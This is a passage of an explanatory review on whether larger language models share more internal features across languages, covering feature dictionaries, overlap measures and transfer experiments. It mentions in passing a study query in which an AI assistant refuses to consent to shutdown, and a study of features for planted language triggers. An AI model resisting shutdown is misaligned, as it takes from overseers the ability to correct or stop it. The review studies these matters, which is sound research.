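# Why larger language models share more features across languages

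## Features, shared storage and model size

A multilingual language model is a program that predicts text in many languages using one shared set of internal numbers. Its developers train it in a single process on text in all the languages, rather than building a separate part for each, and researchers then have to find out how the model organises what it has learned. For example, it could hold the idea of smallness once and reach it from the English "small", the French "petit" and the Chinese "小", or it could hold three separate copies. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) asks whether the company's own model, Claude, has a "French Claude" and a "Chinese Claude" running in parallel, or some common core.

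In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model from October 2024, prompts asking for the opposite of "small" in the three languages. Of 27 internal components that they had grouped as multilingual, 20 were active in all three prompts. When they replaced the components for smallness with components for heat taken from an English prompt, the model gave the opposite of "hot" in whichever language the prompt used. So the three languages share some machinery, but the overlap is far from total, since only 10 of the 27 components influenced the answer enough to stay in the simplified diagram of every prompt.

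Anthropic also reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku shares more than twice the proportion of its features between languages that a smaller model does. The smaller model might have been expected to share more, since it has less room for duplicates.

### Tokens, layers and parameters

Language models work on tokens, which are whole words, fragments of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary of Google's openly available Gemma 3 models has 262,000 entries, according to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025). The model keeps a list of numbers for each token in a text and revises it in a series of steps called layers. Gemma 3 4B has 34 layers and uses lists of 2,560 numbers, which means it has 2,560 dimensions. Within a layer, a component called attention moves information between positions in the text, and another called the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms the information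 at each position.

What each layer does depends on the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. The "4B" stands for roughly four billion parameters. During training, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and an algorithm then shifts the parameters slightly to make good predictions more likely. This is repeated over trillions of tokens. The procedure includes no rule that "petit" and "small" mean the same thing. Some developers, including the Gemma 3 team, add translated texts to the training data, but the task is still prediction, and any link between the two words has to form because it helps the model predict.

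### What a feature is and how researchers find one

A feature is a direction or unit in a model's internal activity that responds to one recognisable property of the text, such as the past tense or the idea of smallness. If the 2,560 numbers are the coordinates of a point, a direction is a particular way of moving that point, raising some coordinates and lowering others. When several features are active, their movements add up. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) describe this picture in detail in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They acknowledged that they had no satisfactory definition of a feature, and considered three without firmly committing to any. Cross-lingual sharing means that the same feature is active for the same content in different languages, and plays the same role in each.

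A neuron, meaning a single number in the list, usually does not stand for just one feature. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) cite a neuron from a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A count of neurons active in both English and Korean would include this one as shared, although it holds no concept common to the two languages.

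Researchers therefore train a second network, called a feature dictionary here, to separate the mixture. The most common kind, the sparse autoencoder, takes the model's list of numbers at one layer and rewrites it as a sum of a few directions from a very long catalogue. It is trained to match the original list closely while using few catalogue entries. The autoencoders that Qian and Scherrer (2026) used on Gemma and two other models in *Language Defaults Before Content* have tens or hundreds of thousands of entries, of which some hundreds are active at a time. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Mosconi and colleagues (2026) trained much larger ones, with up to 34 million entries, on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, and found features that responded to the same thing in several languages and even in images.

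Lindsey and colleagues used a different tool, a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features across all layers. It imitates the MLPs' calculation, whereas an autoencoder redescribes the activity at one point. Each feature reads from one layer and contributes to the output of that layer and later ones, so researchers can follow a chain of features from the prompt to the answer. With either tool, researchers label a feature by reading the passages that activate it, then test the label by switching the feature off or forcing it on.

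The reconstruction these tools produce is never exact, and a count of shared features leaves out whatever it misses. Qian and Scherrer found a signal in Gemma 3 4B that pushes output towards English and behaves like a single direction, yet no set of dictionary entries reproduced its effect. A dictionary can also split one feature of the model into several entries, which Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, list among the method's documented failures. If the split followed language lines, one shared concept would look like several separate ones. The text used to train the dictionary also matters. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, argue that fair comparisons between languages need a dictionary trained on equal amounts of each. Brinkmann and colleagues trained theirs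 on mostly English text and still found overlaps of up to 50% among the 32 most influential features for the same grammatical concept in different languages, so the bias does not eliminate the effect, though it is harder to say how much it distorts the effect's size.

### Superposition and interference

A model with 2,560 dimensions can have at most 2,560 completely independent directions, and it almost certainly needs more features than that. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) points out that the vocabulary alone has more than fifty thousand tokens, while the models have a few thousand dimensions at most. The model stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition.

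The smallest useful example, which Shi and colleagues work through, has three features in two dimensions. Three evenly spaced arrows of equal length point out from the centre of a sheet of paper and stand for "small", "past tense" and "question". The model's state is a point on the sheet, and later layers read a feature by measuring how far the point lies along that feature's arrow. If only "small" is present, the point sits at the tip of the first arrow and the reading there is 1. The other two arrows each give a false reading of minus one half, called interference, even though their features are absent.

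When only one feature is present, setting negative readings to zero removes the error, so two dimensions can hold three features. When two are present, the point falls between their arrows, and each reads one half instead of 1. When all three are present in equal strength, their arrows cancel and the point returns to the centre, so no method of reading it can distinguish this case from one with no features present.

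A model can store more features than it has dimensions as long as the features are seldom active together. Most features of language meet this condition, since a typical sentence has nothing to do with smallness, chess or Portugal. In the experiments by Elhage and colleagues, a tiny network had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were active all the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Each added dimension makes room for more than one extra feature, because a space with many dimensions contains an enormous number of nearly independent directions. A wider model can also store the same features with less overlap.

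In this report, capacity means the number of features a model can store and use at tolerable error. Shi and colleagues count seven quantities that researchers call capacity, from the number of directions that fit into a layer to the number of functions a network can compute. Capacity as defined here has no fixed value for a given model, because it depends on how much error is tolerable and how often the features are active together.

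### Where in the model the languages meet

Lindsey and colleagues compared the features active on paragraphs with those active on their translations, and found that overlap was low in the first and last layers and higher in the middle. The usual interpretation is that early layers have to assemble tokens into words, which differ by language, and late layers have to pick a word in the right language, while much of the processing of meaning happens in between. For example, in the French prompt about "petit", the word "contraire" is split into several tokens, and early features combine them before the multilingual features for opposites become active.

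Harrasse and colleagues tested how far this layout depends on the training text. They trained 12-layer models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with English making up from 20% to 90% of the text, and scored each feature by how evenly its activity was spread across the five languages. In every mixture, the scores rose in the middle layers and fell towards the end. A model trained without English showed the same curve, with its peak at layers 5 and 6.

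A similar pattern appears in mixture-of-experts models, in which a router at each layer sends every token to a few of many sub-networks, called "experts". Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, compared the routes of English sentences with those of their translations. The routes differed most in the first and last layers and least in the middle. For Bambara, a language on which the models performed close to chance, the routes differed widely at every layer. *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) reports the same pattern for English, Chinese and Arabic. An expert is a much coarser unit than a feature, so two languages could use the same expert without sharing any features. Still, finding the pattern with such a different measurement makes it less likely to be an artefact of feature dictionaries.

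There is good evidence that late layers are language-specific, but whether the first layers are too seems to depend on the model and on what is measured. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) finds that most language-specific features in Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model from Meta, are in the middle to late layers, while the most widely shared features are in the early to middle layers. *CLaS-Bench* (2026), which examined the larger Llama 3.1 8B, also finds language-specific information concentrated in the second half of the model.

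*Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (Martins and Dunn, 2026) goes further and disputes the whole division. Martins and Dunn took Portuguese, Spanish and French versions of the same sentences and averaged the activity of Llama 3.2 1B for each language. At the first, middle and last layers, 98 or 99% of sentences were closest to the average for their own language, so language was still distinguishable at all three. This corrects the description of middle layers as "language-free", but it does not rule out shared features. A layer with 2,048 dimensions can hold both a direction that marks the text as French and a direction for smallness that French and Spanish share, and the averages would still separate by language.

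Qian and Scherrer's experiments on Gemma 3 4B fit that reading. They copied the model's internal state, one layer at a time, from a successful translation into an unsuccessful one. At layers 15 and 16, the copied state carried a general push towards English, whatever the sentence was about. The sentence's content carried over from layer 17 onwards. The choice of a specific language other than English was settled only around layer 24.

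English has this position in most current models because it is their dominant language, meaning the one with the largest share of the training text. Brinkmann and colleagues note that many of the best multilingual models were trained on text that was over 90% English. Other languages can also be dominant. Martins and Dunn describe earlier work on a Chinese version of Llama in which Chinese took over this position in the middle layers.

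### Three things called "scale"

A "larger" model nearly always means one with more parameters, and "scale" here refers to the number of parameters unless otherwise noted. People also use "scale" for the amount of training data and for training time, measured by how many times the parameters have been updated.

In real models, the number of parameters, the amount of training text and the number of rounds of adjustment tend to rise together. Google trained the Gemma 3 models with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters on 2, 4, 12 and 14 trillion tokens respectively. For the previous generation, *Gemma 2* (2024) reports 2, 8 and 13 trillion tokens for models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. This is mostly because predictions improve with more parameters and with more text, so a developer who pays for a big model has little reason to limit its training data. More text then means more rounds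 of adjustment, unless each round uses a larger batch.

If the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 turned out to share more features between languages than the 1-billion one, the cause might be its size or the seven times as much text it had learned from. Size also involves more than one change, because models grow by adding both layers and dimensions, and only the dimensions give features more room in the sense of the paper-and-arrows picture. Harrasse and colleagues found that their 4-layer models lacked the shared middle that the 12-layer ones had, and they attributed this to depth. But the 4-layer models had also learned from simple translated stories and the 12-layer ones from ordinary web text, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference mattered.

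### Three explanations

Under the compression explanation, languages share features because storing each concept once per language would use up limited capacity. Under the generalization explanation, they share features because larger models learn the abstract structure that predicts text in every language. Under dominant-language anchoring, smaller languages are represented with features that training first built for the most frequent language. The three explanations are compatible, and Brinkmann and colleagues invoke something close to each in a single introduction, citing the saving in parameters, the value of general abstractions, and the head start a model may get from learning English thoroughly first.

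## How much feature overlap grows with size in Claude and in open models

All three explanations apply only if larger models do share more features across languages. The main evidence that they do is a single experiment from March 2025, which compared Claude 3.5 Haiku with a smaller model. Researchers have since compared open models, with mixed results.

### The comparison of two Claude models

The prompts about the opposite of "small" were only one example of features shared across languages. To estimate how common such sharing is in ordinary text, Lindsey and colleagues had Claude translate paragraphs on many topics into French and Chinese. They ran every version through the model and recorded which features became active anywhere in the text.

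Next they compared two versions of one paragraph, such as the English and the Chinese, one layer at a time. They divided the number of features active in both versions by the number active in at least one. The result is the intersection over union (IoU), also called the Jaccard index. It is 1 when two texts activate exactly the same features and 0 when they share none.

Two paragraphs on different subjects still share some features, since both may contain commas, names and past-tense verbs. The researchers therefore repeated the calculation for unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages. If translations overlap much more than unrelated paragraphs do, the extra overlap comes from their shared content, though some of it may come from numerals and names that look the same in both versions.

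Feature overlap was higher in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in the smaller model, with especially large increases for English–Chinese and French–Chinese, the two pairs that don't share an alphabet. English and French share many words and word fragments, so a feature that responds to a particular spelling can be active in both. This rarely happens between English and Chinese, which makes it more likely that the increase reflects features for meaning.

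The text of the paper and Anthropic's summary for general readers both describe the other model as smaller, but neither gives its parameter count. Anthropic has not published one for Claude 3.5 Haiku either. The summary reports that sharing more than doubles in the larger model, but a doubling over a threefold increase in size would be a very different finding from a doubling over a hundredfold one. Comparing two models also can't show whether sharing rises steadily with size, levels off or dips along the way.

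The models probably differ in more than size, since larger models are usually trained on more text. The share of Chinese in that text and the tuning after training may also have differed. A model trained on more Chinese could share more features between English and Chinese whatever its size. The gain would then be largest for the same pairs where Lindsey and colleagues found it to be largest.

### What an overlap figure depends on

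Suppose that, at one layer of a model, an English paragraph and its French translation each activate 200 features, and 80 of these are shared. Together they activate 200 + 200 − 80 = 320 different features, so the IoU is 80/320, or 0.25. An unrelated French paragraph that also activates 200 features shares only 30 with the English one, so the baseline is 30/370, or about 0.08. The table compares this made-up case with three others.

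| Made-up case | Active in each text | Active in both | Active in either | IoU | Baseline IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 200 | 80 | 320 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| More features in common | 200 | 120 | 280 | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| 100 uninformative features added | 300 | 180 | 420 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| 20 common features split by language | 200 | 60 | 340 | 0.18 | 0.08 |

In the second row, the translations have 120 features in common instead of 80, and the IoU rises to 0.43. The proportion of each text's features shared with the other rises from 40% to 60%, so the IoU grows proportionally faster than the sharing itself. In the third row, the translations share no more features related to meaning than in the first, but 100 further features are active in every text. These might mark a position in the paragraph, or respond weakly because the dictionary is imperfect. The IoU is again 0.43, and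 only the higher baseline shows that the extra overlap is unrelated to meaning. Lindsey and colleagues did measure a baseline, but it is unclear from Anthropic's summary whether "more than twice" accounts for it.

The fourth row shows how a larger feature dictionary might lower the IoU without any change to the model. If it splits 20 of the 80 common features into separate English and French entries, the IoU falls to 0.18. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) compared dictionaries of about 16,000 and 262,000 entries on the same model, Gemma 3 27B. As in the fourth row, the larger dictionary gave lower overlap throughout, though its rise and fall across layers hardly changed. Karne attributes the drop to sparser activity in the larger dictionary, so splitting may not be the cause.

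Researchers often train larger dictionaries for larger models. Doing so would tend to hide growth in sharing, so it doesn't obviously explain Anthropic's result. But using the same dictionary size for every model can also skew the comparison, because a dictionary of a given size captures less of a larger model. If the features it misses are mostly rare and language-specific, the larger model will seem to share more than it does.

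The IoU is also limited by the difference in size between the two sets of features. If the English paragraph activates 200 features and the Chinese one only 100, the IoU can't exceed 0.5, even if all 100 are also active in English. A model that understands little Chinese might well produce this kind of imbalance. Part of the gain in a larger model could therefore come from its better Chinese, without any change in how it stores what the smaller model could already express in both languages.

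The measured overlap also depends on which features researchers count. Karne used the features active at the last token of a sentence, because other ways of combining the tokens did not separate translations cleanly from unrelated sentences. Taking the maximum over all tokens pushed the overlap close to 1. Anthropic counts a feature if it is active anywhere in a paragraph, which is somewhat similar to taking the maximum, so its baseline is especially important. Other researchers compare only a short list of the features most useful for a task. In *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025), the overlap between German and English on one such measure was only about 0.10 in a model with nine billion parameters. Figures from different papers are therefore rarely comparable, so finding a trend with size requires applying one method to several models.

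### Why longer texts overlap more

Anthropic researchers later found that longer text samples gave a higher IoU, which could have indicated a problem with the original experiment. Jermyn and Gurnee (2025) reported the result in September in *Circuits Updates*, a series of informal research notes.

For example, a feature that is active by accident on 1% of tokens would have about a 10% chance of appearing at least once in a text of 10 tokens, and about a 63% chance in a text of 100 tokens. If all features behaved like this, two texts would have an IoU of around 0.05 at 10 tokens and 0.46 at 100 tokens, whatever they were about. Features that track position in a text could have a similar effect.

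The other possibility was that the model builds up its understanding as it reads, so that it represents later passages more fully and in a way that depends less on the language. To distinguish the two, Jermyn and Gurnee compared only the first sentences of paired English and French paragraphs, then only the last ones. Last sentences are no longer than first sentences on average, so accidental activity should give both the same overlap, but the last sentences usually overlapped more.

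They then repeated the comparison with sentences from unrelated paragraphs and found the opposite pattern, with last sentences overlapping less than first ones. If features for position or accidental activity late in a text had caused the first result, they would have raised the overlap of unrelated last sentences too. We would expect both results if the model has identified each paragraph's topic by the last sentence, because its features would then be more similar for the same topic and more different for different topics.

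This is good evidence that the measure picks up meaning, although Jermyn and Gurnee ask readers to treat such notes as preliminary. They did not compare a larger model with a smaller one, so the result doesn't show whether overlap grows with size. They also used only English and French, whereas the biggest gains in the original experiment involved Chinese. If overlap depends on how much of a text's meaning the model has extracted so far, a model that identifies the topic sooner will score higher on the same paragraph. This could explain some of the difference between Claude 3.5 Haiku and the smaller model. If so, the difference would shrink on longer texts.

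### Feature comparisons within Gemma and Qwen

Open models have known parameter counts, and Karne's study is a useful test because it covers a wide range of sizes with a single method. It takes 300 sentences from a collection of professional translations and compares each English sentence with a Russian paraphrase, so that language, alphabet and wording all differ. In Gemma 3 27B, the IoU for these pairs averaged 0.39 across layers, compared with 0.13 for unrelated sentences, and peaked at 0.57 a little before the middle of the model.

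Karne then repeated the measurements on Gemma 3 1B and 12B with dictionaries of the same size. In all three models, overlap was well above the baseline, and the baselines were nearly identical. Karne concludes that the pattern holds across model sizes, and does not report that overlap grows with size. Because Karne was checking whether the findings held in other models, this is weaker evidence about growth than a study designed to measure it. Still, the 27-billion-parameter model had far more parameters and seven times as much training text as the smallest one, so a strong general trend should have been noticeable.

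*Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) found that feature overlap between languages increased modestly with size in Alibaba's Qwen models. The team looked for features that respond to toxic text in 13 languages. For each language, they compared 2,000 toxic examples with 2,000 clean ones and listed the ten features that were most selectively active on the toxic ones. They did this at each layer of Qwen3 1.7B and Qwen3 8B, then calculated the intersection over union (IoU) of the lists for each pair of languages.

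The overlap was "somewhat stronger and more stable" in the larger model, even though the difference in dictionary size (32,000 and 64,000 entries respectively) might have been expected to reduce it. But lists of ten features give only a coarse measure. Two lists with one feature in common have an IoU of 0.05, and a second common feature raises it to 0.11, so a small change in the ranking can double the figure. The features also concern only one property of text. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports a similar contrast between models, in which features for planted French and German triggers had no overlap at 1 billion parameters and partial overlap at 8 billion.

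Bogdanov and Huang (2026), in *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, compared Qwen3 1.7B with Qwen3 4B and got a different result. The models solved school maths problems in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese, writing out their reasoning each time. The researchers kept only the problems that a model solved in all six languages, which makes it less likely that a low overlap reflects poor understanding of one of them.

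The researchers trained two kinds of autoencoder. The geometry-invariant kind learns to give similar features to the same problem in every language, so its training raises the overlap. The ordinary kind has no such goal, so its overlap is a better measure of what the model does by itself. It allows 128 features to be active at a time, and they calculated overlap as the share of those 128 that two languages had in common.

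In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, this share rose from 12% at layer 16 to 62% at layer 26. In the 4-billion-parameter model, it rose from 16% at layer 21 to 51% at layer 34. Both ranges start a little past the middle of the model and finish near its end, so the larger model did not share more features at comparable depths. Bogdanov and Huang describe the two as closely tracking each other. But the difference in size is small, and sharing might still increase over a wider range of sizes.

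A shared feature must also have the same effect in both languages. To test this, Bogdanov and Huang replaced the values of the common features in one language with their values from another, and measured how far the model's next-token predictions shifted. In the first four layers they examined, the shift per common feature was around 0.04 in the smaller Qwen model and between 0.007 and 0.017 in the larger one. Near the end, the shifts were almost the same, at 0.0085 and 0.0065. These results suggest that the common features are more interchangeable between languages in the larger model, a difference that a simple count can miss. However, the comparison covers only one pair of models, and each was processing its own solutions.

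The differences between families were much larger. In Gemma 3 4B, 87% to 96% of active features were shared between languages, compared with only 4% to 6% in Llama 3.2 3B and 1% to 17% in Phi-3-mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters. Since models of roughly the same size differ this much, size can't be the main thing that determines overlap, at least for this method.

Gemma's figure is also much weaker evidence than it seems, because about 90% of the model's active features were the same even between different maths problems. In one check, substituting values from a different problem disturbed its predictions no more than substituting values from the same problem in another language. This matches the third row of the table, where the baseline is high and there is little sign of shared meaning. A 90% share corresponds to an IoU of about 0.8, twice what Karne found using a stricter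 count in a much larger Gemma 3 model.

### Comparisons that use other parts of the model

Researchers can also look for sharing without feature dictionaries, by studying attention heads, the many separate units in each layer's attention component. In *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026) looked for the heads that make a verb agree with its subject, as in "I speak" and "she speaks".

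Researchers gave a model two prompts that differed only in the pronoun. They then copied the output of one attention head from the first prompt's run into the second, and measured how much this pushed the model towards the first prompt's verb form. They repeated this for every head to map which ones affect the verb form, and made such maps for 29 languages. Among languages that change the verb with the subject, the average correlation between maps was 0.59, so similar heads affect the verb form in many of them.

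To test for an effect of size, Gidi and colleagues used a smaller set of languages to compare five multilingual BLOOM models (560 million to 7.1 billion parameters), two Gemma 2 models and three Qwen2 models. Similarity rose with size in some families but flattened out or changed only modestly in others. Models that were more accurate at the task did not reliably have more similar maps, which is evidence against the idea that models automatically share more as they get better at a task.

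Heads, like experts, are coarser units than features, and subject–verb agreement is a narrow test. Larger models might share more of their general concepts across languages while handling verb endings much as smaller models do. Gidi and colleagues' result limits how general the trend can be, but it doesn't directly contradict Anthropic's experiment.

The generation of a model may matter as much as its size. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language*, examined 20 open models in English, Chinese, Thai, Swahili, French and German. They looked for neurons (here, single rows or columns in a model's tables of parameters) whose removal noticeably changed the model's output in a given language. They compared the number of neurons that mattered in all six languages with the average number of other neurons that mattered in each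 language.

This ratio rose from Qwen1.5 7B to Qwen2 7B and again to Qwen2.5 7B, although the models are about the same size. Across groups of similar models, it also rose with scores on multilingual tests. The average correlation was 0.92, which is less striking given that a group may contain only three models. These results still matter for the Claude comparison because they show that overlap can increase for reasons other than parameter count. A new generation usually brings different training data and methods, and Anthropic's two models may have differed in the same ways.

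One study seems to have found the opposite of what Anthropic found. *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance* (Lim, Aji and Cohn, 2025) compared three sizes of Gemma 2, up to 27 billion parameters, and three of Qwen 2.5, up to 32 billion. It used the logit lens, which takes the model's state at an intermediate layer and turns it into word probabilities using the step normally applied to the last layer. On multiple-choice questions in languages other than English, this showed whether the state was closer to the answers in the question's language or to their English translations.

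The smaller models leaned towards English in their middle layers, and the larger ones more towards the language of the question. In Gemma 2 27B, that language overtook English from layer 22 onwards. Lim and colleagues conclude that larger models are more likely to leave the shared representation and work in a language-specific space.

That conclusion depends on treating closeness to English words as the sign of a shared representation. But a state marked as French can still contain shared features, as with the sentence averages of Martins and Dunn, and the logit lens would then favour French words. So a larger model could move away from English and still share more features. The result is better evidence against the idea that models rely increasingly on English as they grow. Showing that it conflicts with Anthropic's finding would require measuring features in the same Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5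 models.

### Languages for which the trend holds

Anthropic's experiment covered three languages with plentiful text, and there is little evidence for less common ones. In both model sizes, the toxicity features in *Qwen-Scope* overlapped most among European languages and much less between distant ones. A larger model may therefore share more features across languages on average and still process distant languages rather differently.

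Karne's Serbian results show the problem particularly well because people write Serbian in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, and software can convert one version into the other without changing a word. Karne selected features that were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and whose labels described content, then checked how often they were inactive on the same sentence in other forms. At the deepest layer tested in Gemma 3 27B, they were inactive on 7% of English paraphrases, 15% of the original Russian sentences, 26% of Serbian sentences in Latin letters, and 35% of those in Cyrillic.

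The selection gave English and Russian an advantage over Serbian, but it can't explain the gap between the two Serbian versions. Karne suggests that the cause is how often each form appeared in the training data. English accounts for 40 to 45% of web pages in a large public collection, Russian for 6 or 7%, and Serbian for less than 0.3%, most of it probably in Latin letters. The ordering was the same in the 1-billion-parameter model and in the largest model, which has 12 billion.

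There is solid evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku has more feature overlap than one smaller model on text in English, French and Chinese, and weaker evidence of a similar increase in Qwen. These results don't yet establish that overlap generally grows with size. Simple counts don't show the increase in the closest pair of Qwen models, nobody has reported it across Gemma 3, and comparisons of attention heads show it in only some families. It is still unclear whether extra parameters increase sharing at all for rarer languages. The evidence so far doesn't fit well with an explanation that predicts a steady rise in every family and language.

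## Whether transfer between languages improves as models grow

Researchers can also study sharing without examining a model's internals, by testing whether text in one language makes the model better at another. This effect is usually called transfer. Measuring it requires no feature dictionary, so researchers avoid the problems with overlap counts and can study models whose internals are secret.

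Transfer is only indirect evidence of shared features. Suppose a model has read about a small monastery only in Serbian, and gives the correct founding date when asked in English. Something it learned from Serbian text must be available in English. But the model could have a single feature for the monastery, or it could convert the English name into the Serbian one and look up the date in a store it normally uses only for Serbian text. Training on one language can also improve performance in a related one through shared spellings, without any shared features for meaning. If the model had read about the monastery in both languages, correct answers in both wouldn't be evidence of transfer.

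### Training passages that influence answers in other languages

An early sign that transfer grows with size came from Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*. They wanted to know which training passages push a model towards a particular answer. The direct test is to add another copy of a passage to the training data, train the model again and see whether the answer becomes more likely. Doing this for every passage would be far too expensive, so they used influence functions, which estimate the result from the finished model:

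influence = −∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L

Here L is the model's prediction error on the passage, and −∇L is the change to the parameters that would reduce it fastest. H describes how sharply the error on the whole training set rises when the parameters move. Multiplying by the inverse of H shrinks any change that would worsen many other predictions. ∇f converts the remaining change into a change in f, the model's score for the answer. A large positive influence means another copy of the passage would make the answer more likely.

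The researchers tested two queries on models with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. In one query, an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down. The other is a simple factual sentence about water. For each model, they found the ten English passages that most influenced each English query, then measured the influence of the same passages on Korean and Turkish translations of that query. The influence on the translations was close to zero in the smallest model and grew steadily with model size.

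This is suggestive, but there were only two queries, and the ten passages differed from model to model. In the smallest model, the top passages for the shutdown query mostly shared words with it, such as "continue" and "existing". One of these passages was about bishops in colonial America. We wouldn't expect a match between English words to help with Korean. In the largest model, the passages were related by theme, including a scene in which a spaceship's computer pleads with its crew to stay. The growth in cross-lingual influence may therefore be one effect of a general shift from matching words to matching ideas.

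This objection applies less to the water query, because even the smallest model's top passages for simple factual queries often contained the relevant information. But if that model knew very little Korean or Turkish, there would have been little for English passages to improve.

Influence functions describe small changes around the finished parameters, and Grosse and colleagues expect them to miss large reorganisations of a model's internals during training. If two separate features for smallness merged into one halfway through training, this method could miss the passages that caused the merger.

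### The curse of multilinguality

Text in other languages can also make a model worse. If the model's size stays fixed, adding more languages eventually lowers its performance in each of them. The developers of XLM-R, a multilingual model from 2020, called this the "curse of multilinguality". In 2023, Chang and colleagues used small models to study the problem in about 250 languages, and suggested that the models were running out of capacity.

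That has been the standard explanation since, but it is hard to test. *Capacity Constraints and the Multilingual Penalty for Lexical Disambiguation* (Trott and Rivière, 2026) compared 20 single-language models with four multilingual ones from similar families. It tested how well each model's internal states predicted human judgements about ambiguous words, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". The multilingual models did worse in both English and Spanish, even after adjusting for parameter count.

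They then looked for the cause and found three differences in the multilingual models. The internal states for different words pointed in more similar directions, which might mean that the space was more crowded. The models also split words into more tokens, and in Spanish they attended less to the word that resolved the ambiguity. Together, these differences statistically accounted for the whole penalty. Crowding is the closest of the three to capacity as defined here, but on its own it explained little more than whether a model was multilingual did. Tokens and attention explained much more, though greater attention unexpectedly went with worse performance. These are correlations in fairly old models, but they suggest that part of the curse comes from covering many languages with one vocabulary, which has little to do with storing features.

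### Help and interference in the ATLAS experiments

*ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on how the curse of multilinguality changes with model size. The team ran 774 training experiments on models with 10 million to 8 billion parameters. Because they set the model size and the amount of text, they could vary one without the other, which isn't possible when comparing finished models like Claude or Gemma.

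The transfer score measures whether training on one language, such as Spanish, helps a model with another, such as Portuguese. One model was trained on d = 42 billion tokens of Portuguese. A second model, trained on equal parts Spanish and Portuguese, needed b tokens to reach the same prediction error on Portuguese. The score is (2d − b)/d.

If the second model needs 84 billion tokens, the score is 0. Half of those tokens are Portuguese, so it has trained on the same 42 billion Portuguese tokens as the first model, and the Spanish has neither helped nor hurt. If it needs only 63 billion, the score is 0.5, because the Spanish has replaced 10.5 billion tokens of Portuguese. If it needs 105 billion, the score is −0.5, and the Spanish has interfered. Researchers who train models on artificial copies of a language use a similar measure, called token efficiency.

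At two billion parameters, languages usually interfered with each other. The average transfer score was −0.23 for pairs of languages with the same script and −0.39 for pairs with different scripts, although Longpre and colleagues estimated most of the scores from experiments that used less compute. English was one of the five most helpful languages for 19 of the 30 languages they tested.

Larger models had better transfer scores. Scores rose modestly for pairs in which one language already helped the other, as Spanish helps Portuguese. The more important change was in pairs in which one language interfered with the other, as English does with Chinese. Their negative scores moved closer to zero. Longer training did not have the same effect. The gap between helpful and interfering pairs appeared early in training and stayed much the same.

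The researchers also trained models on equal amounts of text in 4 to 50 languages, and fitted a formula to the prediction error in each language:

error = E + A · K^0.11 / N^α + B · K^−0.04 / D^β

K is the number of languages, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens per language, and the other letters are constants. The first term, E, is the error that no model can avoid. The second is the error from limited model size, and the third is the error from limited text. With four times as many languages, the second term grows by about 16% and the third shrinks by about 5%. Adding languages therefore leaves less capacity for each one, but each also needs slightly less text of its own.

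To support four times as many languages without losing quality, a developer would need a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as much text in total, or 32% less text per language. If the model used separate parameters for each language, it would have to be about four times as large. Longpre and colleagues' result is strong evidence that languages share a lot of machinery, although it doesn't show how much of that machinery consists of features for meaning.

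### Accuracy and consistency

If larger models shared more knowledge between languages, we might expect them to give the same answer to a question in any language. Lim and colleagues tested this on the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models whose middle layers they had examined with the logit lens. They used multiple-choice questions on reading comprehension, general knowledge and common sense. They measured consistency by having each model rank the possible answers in two languages and calculating the correlation between the rankings. They also measured positive transfer, the share of questions a model answered correctly in one language that it also answered correctly in another.

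The larger models were more accurate but gained little in consistency or transfer. The small gain in transfer is striking because positive transfer tends to rise with accuracy anyway. Qwen 2.5 3B, the smallest Qwen model in the study, answered 52% of the reading questions correctly on average, and its positive transfer was 60%. If its successes in different languages had been unrelated, positive transfer would still have been around 52%. Some of the remaining eight points probably come from questions that are easy in every language.

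Lim and colleagues also calculated the average difference between a model's internal state on English questions and on the same questions in another language, then added it while the model was answering in the other language. In Gemma 2 2B, this push towards English improved accuracy, consistency and transfer from English, while a push in the opposite direction reduced all three. The gains were smaller in the larger models. Lim and colleagues suggest that these models have less room for improvement, or that a simple push no longer suits the way they represent languages. They also think that larger models have enough parameters to store and retrieve knowledge separately in each language. If so, a model could improve in every language without sharing more between them.

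### Recall of facts from another language

A weakness of multiple-choice tests is that a model may have read the relevant facts in many languages. Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this in *ECLeKTic* by choosing Wikipedia articles that exist in only one of 12 languages. For example, of the 12 Wikipedias, only the German one has an article on Tobias Meister, the usual German voice of Brad Pitt. They wrote 384 questions from such articles and translated each into the other languages. A model that can name Meister in German but not in Korean has learned the fact but not transferred it.

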